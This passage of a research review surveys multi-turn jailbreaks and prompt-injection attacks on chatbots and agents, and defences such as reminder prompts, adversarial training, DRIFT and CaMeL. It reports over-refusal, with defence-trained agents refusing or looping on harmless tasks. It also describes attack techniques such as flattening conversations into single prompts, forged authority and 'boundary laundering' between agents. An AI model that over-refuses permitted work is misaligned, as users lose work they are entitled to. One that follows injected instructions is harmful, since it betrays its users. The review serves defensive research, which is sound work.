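An attacker who sends fifteen messages has more chances to succeed than one who sends a single message, even without learning anything from the replies. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) makes this objection to research on chatbots. If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 15, this is 14%.

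The results of Jain and colleagues are in this range. Their attackers could make up to fifteen attempts, each in a fresh session. The success rate on the first attempt was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within fifteen attempts, it reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Gemini's 16.8% is so close to this that the final rate cannot show whether the attackers learned anything.

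The timing of the successes is more informative. This table compares the results for all three defenders with what a constant chance of 0.81% per attempt would produce. That value gives the right total after fifteen attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Contests won, of 945 | Expected with a constant chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 35 | 23 |
| 5 | 48 | 37 |
| 10 | 85 | 73 |
| 15 | 108 | 108 |

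The attackers' success rate rose from 0.3% on the first attempt to about 1.7% per attempt on the second and third, then fell to between 0.5% and 0.9%. If they were only drawing repeatedly from the same set of inputs, the rate should never have risen above its first-attempt level, because contests differ in difficulty and the easy ones tend to end first. If the contests were independent, an increase that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

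The contests were not fully independent, because each pair of models repeated each scenario five times, and a single scenario accounts for 30 of the 108 wins. Something other than learning could also explain the increase. An attacker that expects more attempts may begin with a cautious probe, and Jain and colleagues had revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed after several attempts.

Their history control, described earlier, tests the objection more directly. Attackers who made fifteen attempts with no record of the previous ones never succeeded, although a deliberately varied set of inputs might do better. BLINDSPOT's test, which hid the agent's last reply from the attacker, provides similar evidence.

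The formula also applies to AgentLAB's injection results if each turn is treated as a try. Against GPT-5.1, five independent tries at the one-shot rate of 2.1% would succeed at most 10% of the time, and less often if the successes were concentrated in a few easy cases. The longer attack succeeded in 21.5% of cases. But the one-shot rate is based on 3 successes in 144 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and five tries at that rate could succeed up to 27% of the time. The attacker could also revise a text several times, so it may have had more than five tries.

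For GPT-4o, the formula predicts a 99% success rate after five tries, but the longer attack reached only 79.9%, so turns in an episode did not behave like independent tries. An agent that resists an attack once is likely to resist a similar one in the same case, and five turns of a staged task injection may make up only one complete attack.

Attacks with more harmful requests aren't necessarily more successful. The scenarios in *Boiling the Frog* with two risky requests had an attack success rate of 31.5%, the lowest of any category. The first request may have made the agents more cautious, or these scenarios may have been harder.

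### The same dispute in chatbot research

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much an attack's budget and judge affect its reported success. They ran five conversational attacks on 159 harmful requests. Each attack first had its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then all five had the same small budget: ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts. Finally, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5, in per cent:

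| Attack | Original budget, attack's own judge | Small budget, attack's own judge | Small budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |

Chain of Attack lost 35 points because of the smaller budget and another 35 because of stricter judging. Foot-in-the-Door lost little because of the smaller budget but almost 58 points because of stricter judging. Crescendo ranked last under the original conditions and second under the controlled ones.

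Differences like these make success rates from separate papers almost impossible to compare. In *MUSE* (2025), Chain of Attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 4% of cases. Zhang and colleagues tested the same attack on the same model and measured 92.5% under the attack's original settings and 44.7% under the controlled settings. Part of the gap may come from the harmful requests, since MUSE used a different collection of them for the 4% result. Comparisons within one study are safer. In MUSE's tests on that collection, single prompts succeeded in 1.4% of cases on average across five chatbots, Chain of Attack in 6.0%, and MUSE's own attack, which searches through many possible conversations, in 28.6%.

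Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs many different plans. They repeatedly ran Crescendo's message generator, using one general plan with random variation in the wording, and compared it with X-Teaming's generator, which used a new plan for each run. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's eventually matched it. Repeated sampling therefore worked as well as changing the plan, which partly supports the objection that extra turns are just extra tries.

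But each of these runs was a whole conversation in which the attacker read the replies, so the experiment does not show that repeated single prompts would work as well. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Under the controlled conditions, these two were the most successful attacks on all four models, which suggests that reading the replies helps.

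In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) turned 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken chatbots into single prompts. Their method, M2S, combines all the user's messages from a conversation into one prompt, formatted as a list or as program code. These prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time against four chatbots, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. They also used less than half as much text on average.

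This shows that an attacker doesn't always have to deliver the messages one at a time. The conversations may still have been needed, because people wrote many of the messages in response to a chatbot's replies. The single prompt therefore includes the results of an adaptive attack. The comparison may also favour the single prompt, because Ha and colleagues tried three formats for each conversation and used the highest score as the M2S result. The original conversations may have been less effective because their later messages responded to replies that the chatbots under test may never have given.

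A multi-step attack on an agent would be harder to flatten into a single input than a conversational attack. A supplier who plants one text in a report and another in an email cannot combine them if the agent needs the first to find the second. A malicious user could describe a whole chain of tool calls in one message, but a later request may depend on a file name or customer number that only an earlier tool call reveals.

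Some of the apparent benefit of extra turns in agent tests may come from better framing. The single-message baselines in AgentLAB, STING and MT-AgentRisk state the attacker's task fairly openly, while the M2S prompts keep all the framing from the conversation. Some multi-turn attacks by users could also fit into one message, and rewriting them that way would be a useful test of this explanation.

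The advantage of conversational attacks also depends on the type of request. Song and colleagues found that some categories of harmful request seem safe when tested with a single prompt but succeed much more often over several turns. A benchmark with many requests from those categories will show a larger advantage.

### When the defender remembers

The fifteen attempts that Jain and colleagues allowed are not equivalent to a fifteen-turn conversation, because the defender forgot each attempt. When they let it keep the earlier dialogue, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17 of 54. Almost all of that reduction came from one scenario:

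| Defender's task | Wins against a fresh session | Wins when the defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| List the tasks agreed in a meeting | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Help with code without revealing another user's password | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Decide on conference papers using a score threshold | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

In the meeting scenario, the attacker controls part of the transcript and wins if a certain account number appears in one of the listed tasks. A defender that has already seen several doctored transcripts may recognise the next one. Memory made little difference in the password scenario, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost all six contests with or without it. With only 18 contests per scenario in each condition, the experiment could have missed small effects, but the large overall reduction doesn't apply to every type of attack.

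The attacker's instructions in these contests described a defender that starts afresh each time, which was wrong when the defender had memory. With correct instructions, the attacker won 8 of 54 contests against a defender with memory, down from 17 with the incorrect instructions. It is odd that the attacker did worse with accurate information, and the difference could be due to chance. But if the attacker has correct instructions both with and without defender memory, memory reduces the attacker's wins from 31 to 8, a larger drop than from 31 to 17.

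Memory can also help an attacker. In the small Crescendo experiment described earlier, LLaMA-2 70B was far more likely to comply with a borderline request after answering a milder question. The attacker used the model's previous answer to make the next request seem natural, while most attempts in the contests by Jain and colleagues were new versions of an attack that had just failed. Failed attacks in the conversation history warn the defending model, but the model may be more likely to keep cooperating if the history shows that it has already done so.

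Some attackers can choose whether to target an agent that remembers their earlier attempts. If an office assistant handles each email in a new session, an outsider can send one doctored message after another without the assistant noticing the pattern. But an attack that leads an agent through several connected actions usually requires the agent to remember at least some of them, which also gives the agent a chance to notice the attack.

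## How training and system design limit changing attacks, and what they cost

Developers can also change the agent itself so that hostile text influences its actions less. The simplest change is to add an instruction to the prompt. Developers can also train the model to resist attacks, or have the surrounding program restrict what the model can do. Any of these changes can block legitimate work, so a low attack success rate is of little use unless the agent still completes ordinary tasks.

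### Instructions added to the prompt

Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of added text in AgentLAB. Against malicious users, they used a self-reminder, a passage in the system prompt that stresses safety. Against attacks through the environment, they repeated the user's request at every round of the interaction, which keeps it recent in the agent's context. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, without and with the added text:

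| Agent's model | Persuasion (self-reminder) | Tool chaining (self-reminder) | Objective drifting (repeated request) | Task injection (repeated request) | Memory poisoning (repeated request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 → 41.4 | 96.3 → 81.5 | 92.2 → 69.0 | 93.1 → 95.1 | 48.0 → 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 39.3 | 94.1 → 82.4 | 79.2 → 51.7 | 79.9 → 66.7 | 63.3 → 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 → 24.1 | 90.4 → 76.0 | 67.4 → 37.9 | 86.8 → 68.1 | 34.6 → 24.3 |
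| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 → 20.7 | 94.6 → 75.7 | 73.7 → 31.0 | 21.5 → 20.8 | 51.3 → 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 → 10.3 | 95.9 → 61.2 | 15.8 → 10.3 | 43.1 → 31.9 | 67.3 → 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 → 6.9 | 73.3 → 57.9 | 5.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 38.8 → 8.1 |

On average, the self-reminder cut the success rate of persuasion from 56% to 24%, but it cut the rate for tool chaining only from 91% to 72%. The Llama Guard detector worked better against tool chaining than against persuasion. A persuasive user eventually has to ask for the harmful action, and a reminder may help the model refuse it, but many of the requests in a tool chain give the model no reason to refuse.

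Repeating the user's request worked better against objective drifting than against task injection. Text that promotes a different goal contradicts the request, while an injected task can look like an extra part of it.

AgentLAB's attacker reacts to the agent's replies, but Jiang and colleagues did not design attacks to get past the added text. Some samples also look small. With the added text, the success rates for persuasion and objective drifting match whole numbers of successes out of 28 or 29 cases, which would give margins of error of up to 18 percentage points.

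Repeating the request also takes more computing. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o mini agent. Attack success fell from 30.7% to 15.5% and task completion hardly changed, but the agent used 6.6 times as many tokens.

Talokar and colleagues tested a safety prompt on Qwen3-Next against STING's adaptive attacker. With up to five plans per task, the prompt lowered the AgentHarm score by an average of 37.3% across seven languages, far more than either filter they tried. In English, the score fell from 67.8 to about 41, still above the 35.1 that the undefended model scored on single harmful prompts. The safety prompt therefore removed most of the advantage of a long attack but did not make the agent safe. It also lowered scores on harmless tasks by 5.8%, and, as with the filters, this loss could be larger in a long conversation.

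Letting the model reason before it acts had a smaller effect. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 14.5% lower in English than the non-reasoning version. GPT-5.1 was also safer with reasoning, although medium effort was slightly safer than high effort.

### A rule about which text to trust

A specific instruction can fix one weakness without fixing another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph about provenance (where a text comes from) that told the defending model to prefer the main task material when later additions contradict it. Claude Opus then attacked three models in six scenarios, adapting its attacks over up to fifteen attempts, as in the main contests.

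The attacker won 110 of 270 contests without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it. The effect varied widely between scenarios:

| Scenario | Wins without the paragraph | Wins with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers with a score threshold | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A game, with forged authority | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Tasks agreed in a meeting | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Audit of a vendor | 6 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
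| Coding help, with another user's password in the context | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The sixth scenario accounts for the remaining wins, 33 without the paragraph and 28 with it. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the first two scenarios in the table, where the attacker relies on forged authority. A false update to a reviewer's score contradicts the original score, and the paragraph specifies which one counts.

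The password scenario involves no such contradiction. The password is already in the model's context, and the attacker only has to get the model to reveal it. In one contest, Claude Opus refused a direct request for the password but then printed it while explaining how to encode a database connection.

The rule could also make an agent ignore an honest correction that arrives late. The experiment counted only attacks, so it does not show how often that would happen.

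Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which participants wrote attacking and defending programs around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers had up to ten attempts, and their success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points across the defending programs. In separate tests on practice scenarios, the median team's program answered 96.6% of harmless requests helpfully on the first try.

### Training against attacks that evolve

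Developers often train models to resist injection using a fixed collection of attacks, most of which openly demand a harmful action. CODEL, the defence by Yang and colleagues, keeps looking for new attacks during training. Each round has two stages:

1. A search program looks for injections that still work against the current model. It chooses the step at which the hostile text appears, then a method of attack, then the wording. It favours choices that have often succeeded and that led to a long delay before the agent left the user's task.
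2. A training program takes the model to the point where it has just read one of these injections, samples several responses and rewards the better ones. By default, a quarter of the training prompts contain no attack.

The reward has separate terms for safety, progress and format. The model gains 2 points for refusing the injection and loses 8 for carrying it out. It gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. It also loses up to 0.5 for badly formatted output. A model that refuses the injection and continues the task therefore gains 3.2 points, but one that refuses and wastes the step loses 0.5. The model completed 83% of user tasks under attack when trained with the progress term, compared with 49% when trained without it.

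On AgentDojo, training Qwen2.5-7B with CODEL cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 63.2% to 77.9%. Another training method, SecOPD, resulted in a similar attack success rate of 4.6%, but the model completed only 27.3% of ordinary tasks.

To test whether training on evolving attacks helps, Yang and colleagues trained another version of the model on a fixed set of attacks. The success rate of those attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, which left the model little more to learn from them. In the final test, attacks succeeded against this version 9.7% of the time, more than twice the rate for the full method. Most of the AgentDojo rates match whole numbers of successes in 118 cases, so the difference is roughly 11 successes against 5. This favors evolving attacks but could be due to chance.

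Yang and colleagues also tested the trained CODEL model on two sets of new attacks that adapt to the defence they face. These attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injection. CODEL's rates were still two to three times as high as its rate for the AgentDojo attacks.

Training a model on more attacks does not guarantee a better defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared training data from two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar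 attacks. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

Such a difference could arise by chance, but Zorz reports the same pattern in three of the four setups. The researchers think the attackers kept reusing the same few tricks. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but these compared wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on such attacks may learn to resist a few tricks very well but remain open to others. The result compares only the two trained copies, so it doesn't show that either was easier to hijack than the untrained model.

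The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made injections succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks worked on them before training. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training.

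### Current models without added defences

Some frontier models now resist nearly all ready-made injections. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 attacked cases each, using a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 0% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's task.

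The attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test did not adapt. Adaptive attacks in BrowseSafe++ succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 65% of tasks within 64 attempts. The two tests use different tasks and injections, so the difference in results can't be attributed entirely to adaptation. Even so, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their zero attack success rate as evidence of general robustness, because large-scale adaptive testing elsewhere has found successful attacks against every frontier model it covered.

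### Planning before the agent reads untrusted text

Another approach is to set the agent's permissions before it reads anything other than the user's request, so outsiders can't influence them.

The simplest version is a tool filter, which gives the agent only the tools the task seems to need. In the AgentDojo comparison by Li and colleagues, it reduced attack success from 30.7% to 7.6% and used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool the task requires. The office assistant needs to send email, so even with a filter it could still email the customer list to a supplier.

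DRIFT, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, also restricts how the agent uses its tools. It has three parts, each built around a language model:

- The planner reads the user's request and writes a list of expected tool calls, with requirements for their arguments. For the office task, the last call would be an email to the regional managers.
- The validator compares each proposed call with the plan. If the agent departs from the plan only to read something, the validator allows it. If the agent wants to change data or contact someone, the validator judges whether the action fits the user's request, and otherwise asks the user. The tests counted such a question as a rejection.
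- The isolator reads each tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request before the result enters the agent's memory.

Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time to an agent built on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
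| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

A fixed plan alone stopped most attacks, but it also made the agent fail about a third of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. Success with a fixed plan dropped sharply once a task needed three or more tool calls, but it stayed stable when the validator could revise the plan. The full system used 2.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

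DRIFT allows the assistant to read data even when the plan doesn't include it, which could still help an attacker who spreads an attack over several texts. The supplier's comment in the sales report could lead the assistant to search the mailbox for the supplier's email. The isolator would then have to detect that one of the texts conflicts with the user's request, although each could look like an ordinary office message.

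Li and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but only ones that rewrote single injections to fool the isolator. Hand-written versions succeeded 2.1% of the time, and versions from an automated search succeeded 2.0% of the time. The search optimised its text on only a sample of cases, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

DRIFT also performed poorly on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks where the right steps are hard to predict. Every defence that Li and colleagues tested on it either let many attacks through or blocked too much ordinary work.

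### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

CaMeL enforces the separation more strictly. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and how to use their results. The planner never receives those results. When the program requires summarising a document or extracting something from it, a second model with no access to tools does so. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a call that breaks a security policy.

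For the office task, the program would find the report, pass its text to the second model and email the summary to the managers. A comment in the report could not make the program email the supplier as well, because the model that writes the program never reads the comment. This protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so repeatedly rewriting the comment does not weaken it.

The attacker can still affect the data. A false figure in the report could end up in the summary, and if the program makes a choice based on a tool result, the attacker may influence that choice. Objective drifting could therefore still work when the attack consists of misleading product information. Security policies can limit some of these effects, for example by blocking an email that would send private data to someone without permission to read it.

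CaMeL let no attacks succeed in the AgentDojo comparison by Li and colleagues, but the agent completed only 35.4% of user tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% without a defence, and used 7.4 times as many tokens. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn. CaMeL relies on a program written in advance, which can't easily handle a task where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

### When agents give each other instructions

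CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, one that could query a database, and one that could send notifications. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the details to an outside address.

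The first two agents behaved correctly, because their planners never saw the database's contents. But the coordinating agent's program put the summary inside its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator's messages as user instructions, so its planner read the hostile text and wrote a program with an extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another.

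They also proved that the problem is general, assuming that agents can use tool results when they write to each other. If an agent that reads from an untrusted source directs another agent, some user request will lead it to include the untrusted data in an instruction to that agent. If it only receives instructions, it can return the data to the agent above it, which can include the data in a second instruction. Either way, untrusted data can affect an agent's plan.

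Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the receiving agent's program can use without showing it to the planner. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result and preserves the record of where each piece of data came from.

These are the attack success rates in the test with 949 cases per model:

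| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL accounts for almost all of the reduction. Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more of the 4,745 attacks, all of them cases of boundary laundering. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could probably exploit it far more often, using the method shown in the demonstration with the job applicants.

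On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner must write code to process those results without ever having access to them.

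Refusals also reduced the number of harmless tasks that Claude Fable 5 completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and suggest that it may have recognised an environment built for testing prompt injection. The count can't come from the runs without CaMeL, because the model completed 69% of the same tasks in those runs. It may come from the runs with CaMeL, or include any task that the model refused in at least one setting.

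### Refusals that end whole tasks

A chatbot that wrongly refuses one request loses one answer. An agent that wrongly refuses one step may lose the whole task. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied this in small models after training against injection. They gave the agents 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and sometimes added phrases that resemble attacks to the tool results. Each agent had at most ten steps. The first step came before the agent had read any tool results, so any failure there was unrelated to hostile text:

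| Model and defence training | Valid action at the first step | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The models trained with StruQ mostly failed by writing tool calls that the program could not read, while those trained with SecAlign refused to act. The program treated each failure as a temporary error and asked the model again. The agent often repeated the failure until it ran out of steps, as Mistral-7B with SecAlign did in 99% of tasks.

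At least one model can recover from such loops, although Li and Zhao describe them as unrecoverable. Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still finished 80% of them.

Tasks counted as finished may also not have succeeded. In every row, the completion and timeout rates add up to 100%, which suggests that a task counted as finished whenever the agent stopped before the limit. This could explain why Meta SecAlign seems to barely reduce the completion rate here. In the tests of CODEL, the same type of training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 73% to 46%.

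Larger models also refuse work they should do. BLINDSPOT, the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, pairs its attacks with closely matched requests that the rules permit. An agent can't do well on both by reacting to suspicious wording alone. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, in per cent:

| Agent's model | Unsafe completion under attack | Harmless requests completed | Harmless requests refused |
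|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 95 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 74 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 98 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 90 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 85 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 70 | 29 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 62 | 32 |

Asif and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74% of the harmless requests, while Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% and was only slightly less robust to attacks. But Llama's reported completion and refusal rates, 98% and 9%, add up to 107%, so they can't both be right if they describe the same requests. If the refusal rate is correct, Llama completed at most 91%, which is still well above Claude's rate.

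Refusals explain 16 points of Claude's 26-point shortfall. In the remaining tenth of cases, it neither completed the request nor wrongly refused it.

Mistral Large 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused harmless requests most often and also had the highest rates of unsafe completion, so more refusals did not mean more safety across these models. The harder problem seems to be telling permitted and forbidden actions apart. A model that does this badly will make both kinds of mistake, and making it more cautious would only reduce unsafe completions by increasing refusals of harmless requests.

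### Combining several defences

Using more defences can make an agent appear safe because it barely works. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested 65 combinations and single defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for two of them, with the undefended agent for comparison:

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
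|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Markers around outside text, and a tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four defences that mark or clean text and check tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The adaptive attacks targeted the exact defences in use and their order. The four defences protected the agent no better than the two against these attacks, even though the four had stopped nearly all ordinary work. The agent with two defences also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

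Chen and colleagues examined the 38 harmless tasks that failed with the four defences in place and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence removed information that another needed to approve a tool call. Repairing the points where one defence passes text to the next raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, without letting any of the fixed attacks through.

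### Recovery after drift

When prevention fails, the agent needs to return to the user's task. Telling it to continue may not work, because earlier off-task actions in its context can keep it off task, as Menon and colleagues found. Deleting the recent part of the context removes that influence but does not undo changes the agent has made to files or accounts.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, distinguish three cases:

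- The agent only read things, and the cause was a passing mistake. Returning to an earlier step is enough.
- The agent only read things, but the cause is still there, such as a hostile comment in a shared report. The agent also needs a note about what went wrong, or it will probably meet the same comment and drift again.
- The agent changed something outside its context, such as a file or an account. Someone has to deal with that change before the agent can safely continue.

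In their system, a detector flags the step where drift may have begun. A small language model, separate from the agent, then examines that step and works backwards. For each step that doesn't fit the user's task, it lists any changes the agent made and checks the tools' documentation to see whether they can be reversed. It stops after several consecutive steps that fit the task, because a single normal step could fall within a drifted stretch. If the agent changed nothing, the system returns it to a point before the drift. Otherwise it sends a report to a person, even when the changes are reversible, because the system does not yet include automatic repair.

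If the office assistant had read the supplier's comment and searched the mailbox for the supplier's note, the system could send the assistant back to an earlier step. Once the assistant had emailed the customer list, a person would have to take over.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. They report that the small model generally made correct recovery decisions when given information about the suspected onset. Recovery therefore depends on the detector. The search only moves backwards, so it would miss a harmful email sent at step 5 if the detector placed the onset at step 3.

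Going back can also help an adaptive attacker. An agent that loses the record of a failed attack faces the next one much as it would in a fresh session, without the advantage that memory gave defenders in the contests Jain and colleagues ran. The note about what went wrong could preserve some of that advantage, as long as it warns the agent about the attack without repeating the hostile instruction.
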